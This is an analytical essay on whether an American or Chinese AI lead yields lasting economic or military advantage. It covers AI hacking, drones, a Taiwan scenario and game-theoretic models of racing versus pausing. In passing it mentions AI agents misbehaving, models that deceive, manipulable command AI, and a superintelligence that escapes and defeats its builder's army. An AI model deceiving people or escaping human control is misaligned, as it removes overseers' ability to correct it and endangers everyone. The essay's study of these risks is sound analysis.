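Forethought tentatively concludes that America or China could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop other countries from copying it. It thinks this is most likely if America and its allies extend their export controls to keep autocracies behind. The leader could then make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth.

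This is a serious reason to think a slow takeoff could change the balance of power. But a country could reach AGI several months before anyone else and still not outgrow other countries, because its economy is too small or it sells the technology too freely. China might still be able to outgrow the others after a late start. Forethought thinks it could reach more than half of world output if it came to lead in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

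### What about countries that build neither?

For most governments, the practical question is whose AI to use. The Decoder reports that Singapore's national AI programme relies on Alibaba's Qwen. American warships regularly visit Singapore's naval base, so the choice of Qwen suggests that a government can use a Chinese model without taking China's side.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants AI to answer nurses' questions. It could pay for an American model, which might be more capable, but it could lose access in a dispute with the US government. Or it could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, which might be cheaper and harder for anyone to switch off. Nurses are unlikely to ask about subjects like Taiwan, so the ministry might care less about a Chinese model's political bias than about which model made fewer medical mistakes in Swahili.

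A country that buys its AI from abroad, such as Kenya, benefits from having both America and China as possible suppliers. Competition lowers prices and weakens threats to cut off access. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later helped finance it instead. Kenya might therefore prefer a close contest to a large lead for either America or China.

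But the leading countries may not let others choose freely. Britain planned to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G network, but in 2020, after American pressure and new American restrictions on Huawei's chips, it told phone companies to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by 2027. A country that depended on American chips could face similar pressure over using Chinese models.

Some of the economic harm from AI would be the same whichever country built it first. India and the Philippines together earn more than $200 billion a year from programming, call centres and other services for foreign customers. If AI did that work instead, much of the income could disappear whether the AI was American or Chinese. Their governments would have to replace the lost jobs and tax revenue, and cheap access to AI might help local businesses create some of the new jobs.

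## If the prize is a military advantage, how large and lasting is it?

Even if AI spreads gradually and no country dominates, one country's armed forces could have better AI than another's for months or years. That lead could decide a war, but only if the war happened during that period, the soldiers already had the AI, and the enemy was slow to counter it.

### All-or-nothing weapons and weapons of degree

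Some weapons are all-or-nothing, while others come in better and worse versions. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on technology races, Scott Alexander puts the atomic bomb in the first group, because there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. He puts stealth aircraft in the second. A country without them still has other planes and can shoot at stealthy ones. In 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an American F-117 with a type of Soviet missile that dated from the early 1960s.

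Alexander thinks AI is like stealth aircraft unless takeoff is very fast. A country two years behind would still have AI, just a worse version. He accepts that the gap might decide "a badly timed war", but thinks the country behind could otherwise steal the technology and catch up.

That seems right about AI in general, but a small gap in skill can still determine whether a model gets into a network. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. The institute (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to succeed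 until next year.

The network had no human defenders, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real military network would probably be harder to break into.

A country that had GPT-6 Astra while its rival had only GPT-5.6 Sol would keep its advantage only until the rival got an equally good model or strengthened its own networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Other models beat the institute's hardest test network less than eight months later.

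### Codebreaking and radar

Alexander mentions British codebreaking in the Second World War as a possible exception to his view that computers did not change the balance of power. British codebreakers used machines called bombes to work out the daily settings of Enigma, the German cipher machine. This helped the Allies steer convoys away from submarines. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the Allies could hardly read their messages for about ten months. Meanwhile, German codebreakers read many of the Allies' convoy messages until mid-1943.

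These advantages lasted only months, but they mattered because ships were crossing the Atlantic every week. Ten months of unreadable messages would have done Britain very little harm in 1932, when it was at peace.

Radar shows how much else a country needs besides the invention. Germany had its own radar before the war, and some of its sets were technically better than Britain's, though Alexander doubts that there was a real race, since the Axis did not know it was competing. Britain had the advantage in 1940 because it had connected its radar stations by telephone to control rooms, which combined their reports with those of human observers and sent fighters to the right place. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four parts of a military revolution: new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and changes in organisation. Germany had the new technology in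 1940, but Britain was ahead on the other three.

Radar also shows how long it can take to counter a military advantage. In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The Germans changed their fighter tactics within weeks, and over the following months introduced a radar that the foil did not affect.

### Hacking

A better model probably adds the most military advantage in hacking, because it can do much of the work itself and needs no factory. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public at first because it was so good at hacking. Nolan (2026) reported that on 7 April the company gave it to a group of technology and security firms instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and describes the aim as giving defenders a head start.

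Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about two months. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But finding flaws was easier than checking and fixing them, and a fix doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders' head start would be short.

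Attackers may also find AI easier to use than defenders do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports this view from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker's AI can tell at once whether an attack has worked and try another if it fails. A defender's AI works on a live system, where a bad patch could shut down the company it is supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each change, which slows the defence down.

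So far the results have been mixed. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials saw no matching rise in attacks until the autumn, and in November the British centre described "a marked rise" since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes this largely to hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster than before. Ordinary criminals therefore got useful help from AI within months of Mythos's debut, though probably not enough to break into a well-defended network.

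By late June, Chinese security companies and state universities were building their own AI agents and training specialists in response to Mythos, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). America also loses part of its advantage whenever an American company sells its best model to the public, because Chinese hackers can use it. In September, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

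In a war, an army also needs to get into the right networks before the fighting starts, and the damage from a cyberattack may not last. About an hour before the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disrupted Ukrainian military communications by disabling thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but Starlink terminals began arriving a few days later. An attack like that is most useful if an invasion is already under way.

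### Broken encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026).

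This is the closest recent parallel to Enigma. If the weaknesses eventually made it practical to read a rival's messages, the American government would have had a head start. There is no public evidence that it has read any messages this way, and outsiders cannot judge how useful the weaknesses are without knowing which algorithms they affect.

The announcement also reduced any such advantage. Britain kept its success against Enigma secret for decades, partly so that Germany would not change its machines. Anthropic and OpenAI have told everyone, including China, that there is something to find and it is time to switch. Switching will protect future messages but not those a spy agency has already recorded.

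### What if a Chinese laboratory had been first?

Anthropic warns that Beijing would have used a Chinese Mythos against American infrastructure, and China's rules on software flaws make that more plausible. Since 2021, companies have had to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their network products within two days. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because the business had not told the ministry promptly.

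A Chinese laboratory would therefore have been less likely to organise something like Project Glasswing. Microsoft and Apple might have learned of the flaws only after hackers had used them. Or the laboratory might have published the model's weights, as many Chinese laboratories do, giving attackers and defenders everywhere access to it on the same day. Beijing would have had some reason to avoid that, since Chinese banks and ministries run much of the same software.

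The United States has kept flaws secret too. The National Security Agency reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before losing control of it. In 2017, an unidentified group published the agency's tool, and North Korean hackers used it in an attack that forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. China's government therefore also has reason to worry about who is first. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

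If a Chinese laboratory had found the cryptographic weaknesses first, it might have told only its own government, which could then have tried to exploit them until someone else noticed. That might not have taken long, since two American companies found weaknesses independently.

It probably mattered that American companies were first. Defenders got several months' warning that they might not otherwise have had, and many of their fixes also helped Chinese users, because people use the same software everywhere. If a Chinese company had been first, America would probably have faced a period of worse espionage and more dangerous hacking, which would have been serious, but much less serious than losing a war.

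### Intelligence and targeting

Armed forces collect far more images and intercepted messages than their analysts can study. A better AI model could translate the messages, detect that a missile launcher had moved, and suggest which target to hit first. The country using it would still need satellites and drones to collect the data, and missiles to hit the target. A country with a slightly worse model and twice as many satellites might well find more targets.

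The people being watched can adapt cheaply. Serbian forces fooled NATO pilots with dummy tanks in 1999, and an AI that has studied thousands of photographs of real tanks might also mistake a good dummy for one. (The hunt for nuclear submarines and launchers is the extreme case, and countermeasures seem likely to protect them for some time.)

Jamming can also work quickly. When Ukraine first used Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, about 70% of the shells hit their targets. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that this had fallen to 6% after six weeks because the Russians had adapted their jamming. The shell lost most of its value even though America was still years ahead in guided shells.

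### Drones

Better AI could help drones fly without a radio link, recognise targets and coordinate their attacks. But numbers can matter more than quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a RAND calculation in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 robotic fighter jets, even though each jet is far more lethal.

The numbers fit Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War. It gives a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Numbers count twice, because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If each jet is worth nine drones, the strengths are:

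- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. Suppose a better model then raises the quality of each jet by a third, from 9 to 12. The jets' strength rises to 1,080,000 and they win instead. But the other side could cancel that improvement by adding about 90 drones, an increase of less than 10%.

The law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every other, which is rarely true in real battles, and jets with much longer range might destroy the drones before they came close. Even so, it suggests a disadvantage for a country that leads in AI models but lags in manufacturing. China makes most of the world's commercial drones. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds.

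*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a summary of the same RAND report, recommends that the American armed forces use AI in ways that take advantage of large numbers, deception, delegated command and resistance to cyberattack. That would be a big change for a military that has usually preferred small numbers of very expensive weapons.

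### Command

AI could also help commanders compare plans and issue orders faster. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and some were better, but it lost in six weeks, partly because German commanders reacted much faster. A country whose headquarters could replan a battle in minutes might gain a similar advantage.

To benefit from AI, a military would need reliable communications, data that different units could share, and officers who had practised with the system enough to know when to ignore it. The enemy could jam the links or feed the AI false information. Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced models are still vulnerable to manipulation and may overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and that commanders might rely on them too much in a crisis. A headquarters that used AI to make decisions faster could therefore also make mistakes faster.

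RAND's advice to delegate command would help if communication links failed, because a captain who already had the authority to act would not have to wait for orders. But learning to operate this way takes years of practice, and better AI can't do much to shorten that time.

### How quickly do armed forces get new AI?

Anthropic predicts that armed forces will get new AI abilities within weeks, including hacking, autonomous targeting and drone swarms. It also reports that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support hacking. These purchases are evidence that the Chinese military wants commercial AI, but they do not show how long it takes to get a new model working in combat.

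The United States has mostly been slower to put AI into military use. Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, began in April 2017 and had its first software in use in the Middle East by December, but it did not become a permanent programme with its own budget line until 2023. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, as saying that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential".

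Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, is trying to change this. In a January memo (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to get the newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board to remove obstacles, which he listed as data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring. The number of obstacles helps explain why Anthropic's "weeks" would be hard to achieve, and some of them exist for good reasons. Hegseth was willing to accept less reliable AI in exchange for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

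Thirty days may be realistic for giving officers a new chatbot or hackers a new model, but it isn't for introducing a new drone or teaching a brigade to fight differently. Anthropic's claim is therefore fairly convincing for hacking and much less so for most other kinds of warfare.

Delays can erase a lead or extend it, depending on whose delays are longer. The advantage in the field equals the lead between laboratories, plus the time the follower takes to field the AI, minus the time the leader takes. With a six-month lead between laboratories:

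| Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Advantage in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | Leader, 6 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | Leader, 6 months |
| 18 months | 1 month | Follower, 11 months |
| 1 month | 18 months | Leader, 23 months |

If the American and Chinese armed forces take equally long to adopt new models, a lead in models becomes a military lead of the same length that starts later. If American researchers are six months ahead, but their military takes 18 months to adopt a new ability and China's takes one month, Chinese soldiers get it first. Cutting a year from American procurement would gain twice as much time as the six-month lead in models.

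### A Taiwan crisis during a six-month lead

Suppose that China tries to take Taiwan, and that America intervenes while its best AI is six months ahead of China's. For the lead to decide the war, five things would have to be true:

1. American or Taiwanese forces were already using the better AI when the fighting began.
2. It let them do something important that they could not otherwise have done, such as finding troop ships through heavy jamming.
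3. They had enough missiles, drones and ships to take advantage of it.
4. China did not find an answer before the outcome was settled.
5. The war would have been close without the AI.

Missiles may be the hardest of these to supply. In war games published in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, the United States usually ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. AI that found twice as many ships would be of limited use after that, though it could help the United States avoid wasting missiles on decoys or empty ferries before they ran out.

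The first few days of an invasion could be critical, because troops are most vulnerable while they cross the strait and land. If AI helped sink enough transports in that time, a Chinese countermeasure six weeks later would come too late. A blockade could last for months, which would give both sides time to adapt, and the outcome would depend more on Taiwan's fuel supplies and on how much risk each government would accept.

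A six-month Chinese lead might be more dangerous for America than an American lead would be for China. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, while many American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific. China could use AI to delay them by disrupting the ports, railways and fuel depots they depend on. It may not need the best AI for this, since American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

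The value of a military lead also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance of war over Taiwan in the next ten years, equally likely at any time, and that a six-month lead raises America's chance of success from 50% to 60%. (These numbers are invented.) If America held the lead for only one six-month period, the chance of war in that period would be 1%, and the lead would change the outcome in one case in a thousand. If America stayed six months ahead for the whole decade, the lead would change the outcome in one case in fifty. Given how many people such a war could kill, a lasting lead is a much better reason to care about staying ahead.

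Governments choose when to fight, so a visible American lead might persuade Beijing to wait. But a lead in AI is harder to see than a lead in ships. Rendall and colleagues point out that two countries could go to war with each believing it was likely to win, perhaps because one didn't know that hackers had already broken into its networks. America could not easily correct such a mistake, because if it revealed how it planned to break into China's air defences, China would fix the weakness.

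Beijing might also act sooner if the American lead grows. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, is sceptical of people in San Francisco who think Beijing wants the island for its chips. He points out that Beijing has wanted Taiwan for about seventy years, and that nobody can seize a working chip factory by force. He is probably right about the motive, but AI might still affect when Beijing acts.

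## Does trying to be first make a bad outcome more likely?

A country could be right that it would use superintelligence better than its rival and still make things worse by racing to build it. Suppose again that a future in which people keep control of AI is worth 100 if America builds superintelligence first and 80 if China does, and a future in which they lose control is worth 0. Suppose also that without a race, America has a 60% chance of being first and people have an 80% chance of keeping control, so the expected value is 73.6. If racing raises America's chance of being first to 80% but lowers the chance of control to 70%, the expected value falls to 67.2. With these numbers, racing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of control by less than about three percentage points.

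The answer changes if a Chinese-led future is worth 20 instead of 80, because the same race then raises the expected value from 54.4 to 58.8. People who disagree about racing may therefore disagree about how bad a Chinese-led future would be, how much a race would reduce safety, or both.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of how a race affects safety in their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

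A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.3. The follower would then have almost an s − 0.3 chance of getting 1 point, compared with an expected (1 − e) × s points if it let the leader win. When e is 1, the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so it overtakes whenever s is above 0.3. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. When e is 0.5, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

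In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter enemies with equal skill would take no precautions. The model also shows that adding teams can increase the danger. Better information about who is ahead can increase it too, because teams that know they are level have a strong incentive to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know its position might keep some precautions.

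The model helps explain why people who care about safety might want one country to have a long lead, and might also want the two countries to be less hostile. Its percentages are not forecasts, because real developers would not choose certain disaster.

### When would a government choose to pause?

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a disaster is only as bad as losing to a bitter enemy (e = 1). In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be much worse than that and ask when a selfish government would stop racing. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

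Their model has two countries, a leader and a follower, and four main variables:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead in such things as compute and research. It is 0 if the countries are level.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win than to lose safely. It is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well.
- **Cost of lost control (C):** how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
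- **Uncertainty (σ):** how unpredictable the race is. When it is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Each country either pauses or races. If the winner paused, its AI is certain to be safe, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both countries. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

To see when pausing pays, take two level countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. That is e^1.5, or about 4.5, so the chance of winning rises from 50% to 81.8%. The value of racing is then:

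0.818 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C) = 0.695 − 0.123C

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.59. If losing control would be worse than that, each country prefers to pause as long as the other does. If the other country is racing, pausing cuts the chance of winning to 18%, and by a similar calculation, pausing is the better choice only if C is at least 8.86.

The table shows what each choice is worth to a country at three values of C.

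| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds", and the table has examples of three. When C is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race (Preemption). When C is 5, each wants to do the same as the other, so they might both pause or both race (Trust). When C is 10, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

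The fourth world, Subversion, requires a capability gap. If that gap, Δ, is 0.3, the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. It can pause and still have an 82% chance of beating a follower that races, so it pauses. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 5% to 18%, so it races unless C is at least 3.9. When only the follower races, the chance of catastrophe is about 2.7%, compared with 15% when both race.

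### How far can the model be trusted?

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If W were 0.7 instead of 1, evenly matched countries would prefer a mutual pause once C reached 0.81 rather than 1.59. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold would rise to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. But those surveys did not measure how much a race would add to the risk.

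C is also hard to estimate. With W = 1, a government that thinks being dominated by its rival is as bad as extinction has a C of 0, and it will race if the two countries are level. A government that thinks extinction is far worse might have a C of 10 or 1,000. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. That is some evidence that C is rising, but a government can set up a safety institute without being willing to give up a lead.

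The word "pause" is also misleading, because when both countries pause in the model, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. A real moratorium would leave both countries without one, perhaps for decades, and a government that expected superintelligence to cure cancer might consider that a serious loss. A real pause might also fail to make AI safe if the extra time produced no solution to the control problem.

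The all-or-nothing choice leaves out the option governments are most likely to take, which is to continue with more safety testing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect such a middle course to be rational only in very specific conditions. They also acknowledge that a pause would probably be harder to sustain with more countries, and that the loser of the race might still build its own superintelligence later. To pause, the American government would have to restrain several companies that are also racing one another.

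In the model, racing is not always in a country's interest, even if its rival might race. The model can't be used to tell whether America and China are in such a situation, because nobody knows C or can convert a lead in chips or benchmark scores into a value of Δ.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

People who think a race is inevitable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the first row of the table, for example, each country gains by racing, yet both end up with 0.28 when they could have had 0.50.

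Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, like the second row. Each country would rather hold back if the other did, and would race only because it feared that the other was racing. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

| What the two countries do | Value to this country |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 |
| Both race | 1 |
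| It holds back while the other races | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman value racing alone at only 2 because they think even the winner would be in great danger. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence could defeat any army. If so, a superintelligence that escaped could defeat its builder's army too, and the few people who controlled an obedient one could overthrow their own government. A rival might also attack before the project was finished.

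With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. It could therefore accept very imperfect inspections. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% sure, and if it were worth 11, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

The dispute is therefore about how good it would be to win. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory could protect freedom around the world, so he might put it above 10. Katzke and Futerman are right that the power that makes victory attractive also makes mistakes more dangerous. But their argument doesn't show how likely those mistakes are, and they take no position on how likely people are to lose control. A president who put that risk at 1% could accept most of their argument and still want to race.

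Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about checking whether a rival is holding back. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying also learn its military secrets. They expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since the project would need enormous data centres that are visible to satellites and could be kept separate from military computers. But satellite images can't show what the chips inside a building are doing, and the same data centre might be used both to run a chatbot for customers and to train its successor.

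### Sabotage and preventive war

A country that is losing the race could try to stop the leader instead of overtaking it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this threat might deter countries from trying to dominate the others with AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bomb data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making clear in advance what would provoke one.

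Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubt that countries could see how far a rival had got, or that an attack would stop it. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a company could automate its research without outsiders noticing. A cyberattack might ruin one training run but leave backup copies of the model elsewhere. The saboteur would also need to know when to act. In a slow takeoff, the rival's progress might never seem worth a war at any particular moment. In a fast one, the time to act might pass before a government had reached a decision.

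These problems make sabotage a poor way to enforce a halt, but a country might still try it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They also expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion.

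The United States has considered a preventive attack on China before. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. An attack today would be far more dangerous, because China now has nuclear weapons and could use them to retaliate. But the officials in 1964 expected China's bomb to be a manageable threat, and they might have decided differently if they had expected it to make China unbeatable.

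An attack might also start small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government could be more willing to try a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike on data centres because it might think these less likely to lead to nuclear war. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a war game don't face the consequences of a war, so this is weak evidence about what leaders would do.

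A lead long enough for the leader to pause safely could also be long enough to provoke an attack. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window", meaning its last chance to act. Katzke and Futerman argue that one reason a rival might not attack is that it still thinks it can win, but that requires a close race, which leaves the leader little time for safety.

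America could reduce this danger by promising to share the benefits of its AI or promising not to use it against China's nuclear weapons. But China would have little reason to believe such promises while American officials were saying that the winner takes everything.

### How much time could a lead buy?

The best reply to these models is that America is already ahead and could use its lead to slow down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. His September 2026 plan is an attempt to slow down without letting that happen. It has three steps:

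1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. According to Bauschard, he thinks that until there is an agreement with China, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If American companies were four months ahead, for example, they could together spend up to four months on safety before a Chinese company caught up.

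Amodei thinks the extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when others proposed a pause. The models of 2023 could not act as agents or deceive people in any sophisticated way, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

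But American companies lead by only two to four months. Anthropic hopes tighter export controls will gain them 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be about as much time as Amodei wants. Those controls could make China less willing to cooperate, and the dangerous period might arrive before 2028.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that even two years would be too short. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

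Avi Parrack is more hopeful about what America could do alone in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for Forethought. He argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's, which it would keep if it slowed down. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If so, America could use its whole four-month lead to work on safety and then regain it in under five months.

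That seems too optimistic. If American research were moving almost twice as fast, the gap should have been growing by most of a month every month, but it has stayed at a few months, probably because Chinese companies copy American work. Parrack acknowledges that the lead is largely an illusion if China can steal or distil American models. He wants American companies to use the extra time to improve their security, but his argument is stronger if they improve it first.

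Parrack also argues that a company that slowed down to avoid accidents might move almost as fast as one that rushed, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks to its two pauses, cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, and has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents.

Many safety measures would hardly affect the race. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the specific rules that safety advocates have proposed would reduce American progress relative to China by perhaps 1% or 2%. A law requiring safety tests is therefore much easier to justify than a year's pause, even for someone who cares a great deal about beating China.

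### Have leaders spent their leads on safety?

The argument that a lead improves safety depends on the leader slowing down when it can. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, but the work did not slow down once the German threat was gone.

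AI companies have sometimes held back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI's two pauses are weaker evidence of restraint because both followed failures.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced two voluntary experiments. It would wait 14 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one, and it would delay the start of a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic waited 14 days after every new model throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. He estimates that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime, though he thinks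 this figure is slightly too low.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are uncertain and come from a group that wants a much bigger slowdown, but they suggest that Anthropic has so far offered a delay of days or weeks. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a great difference.

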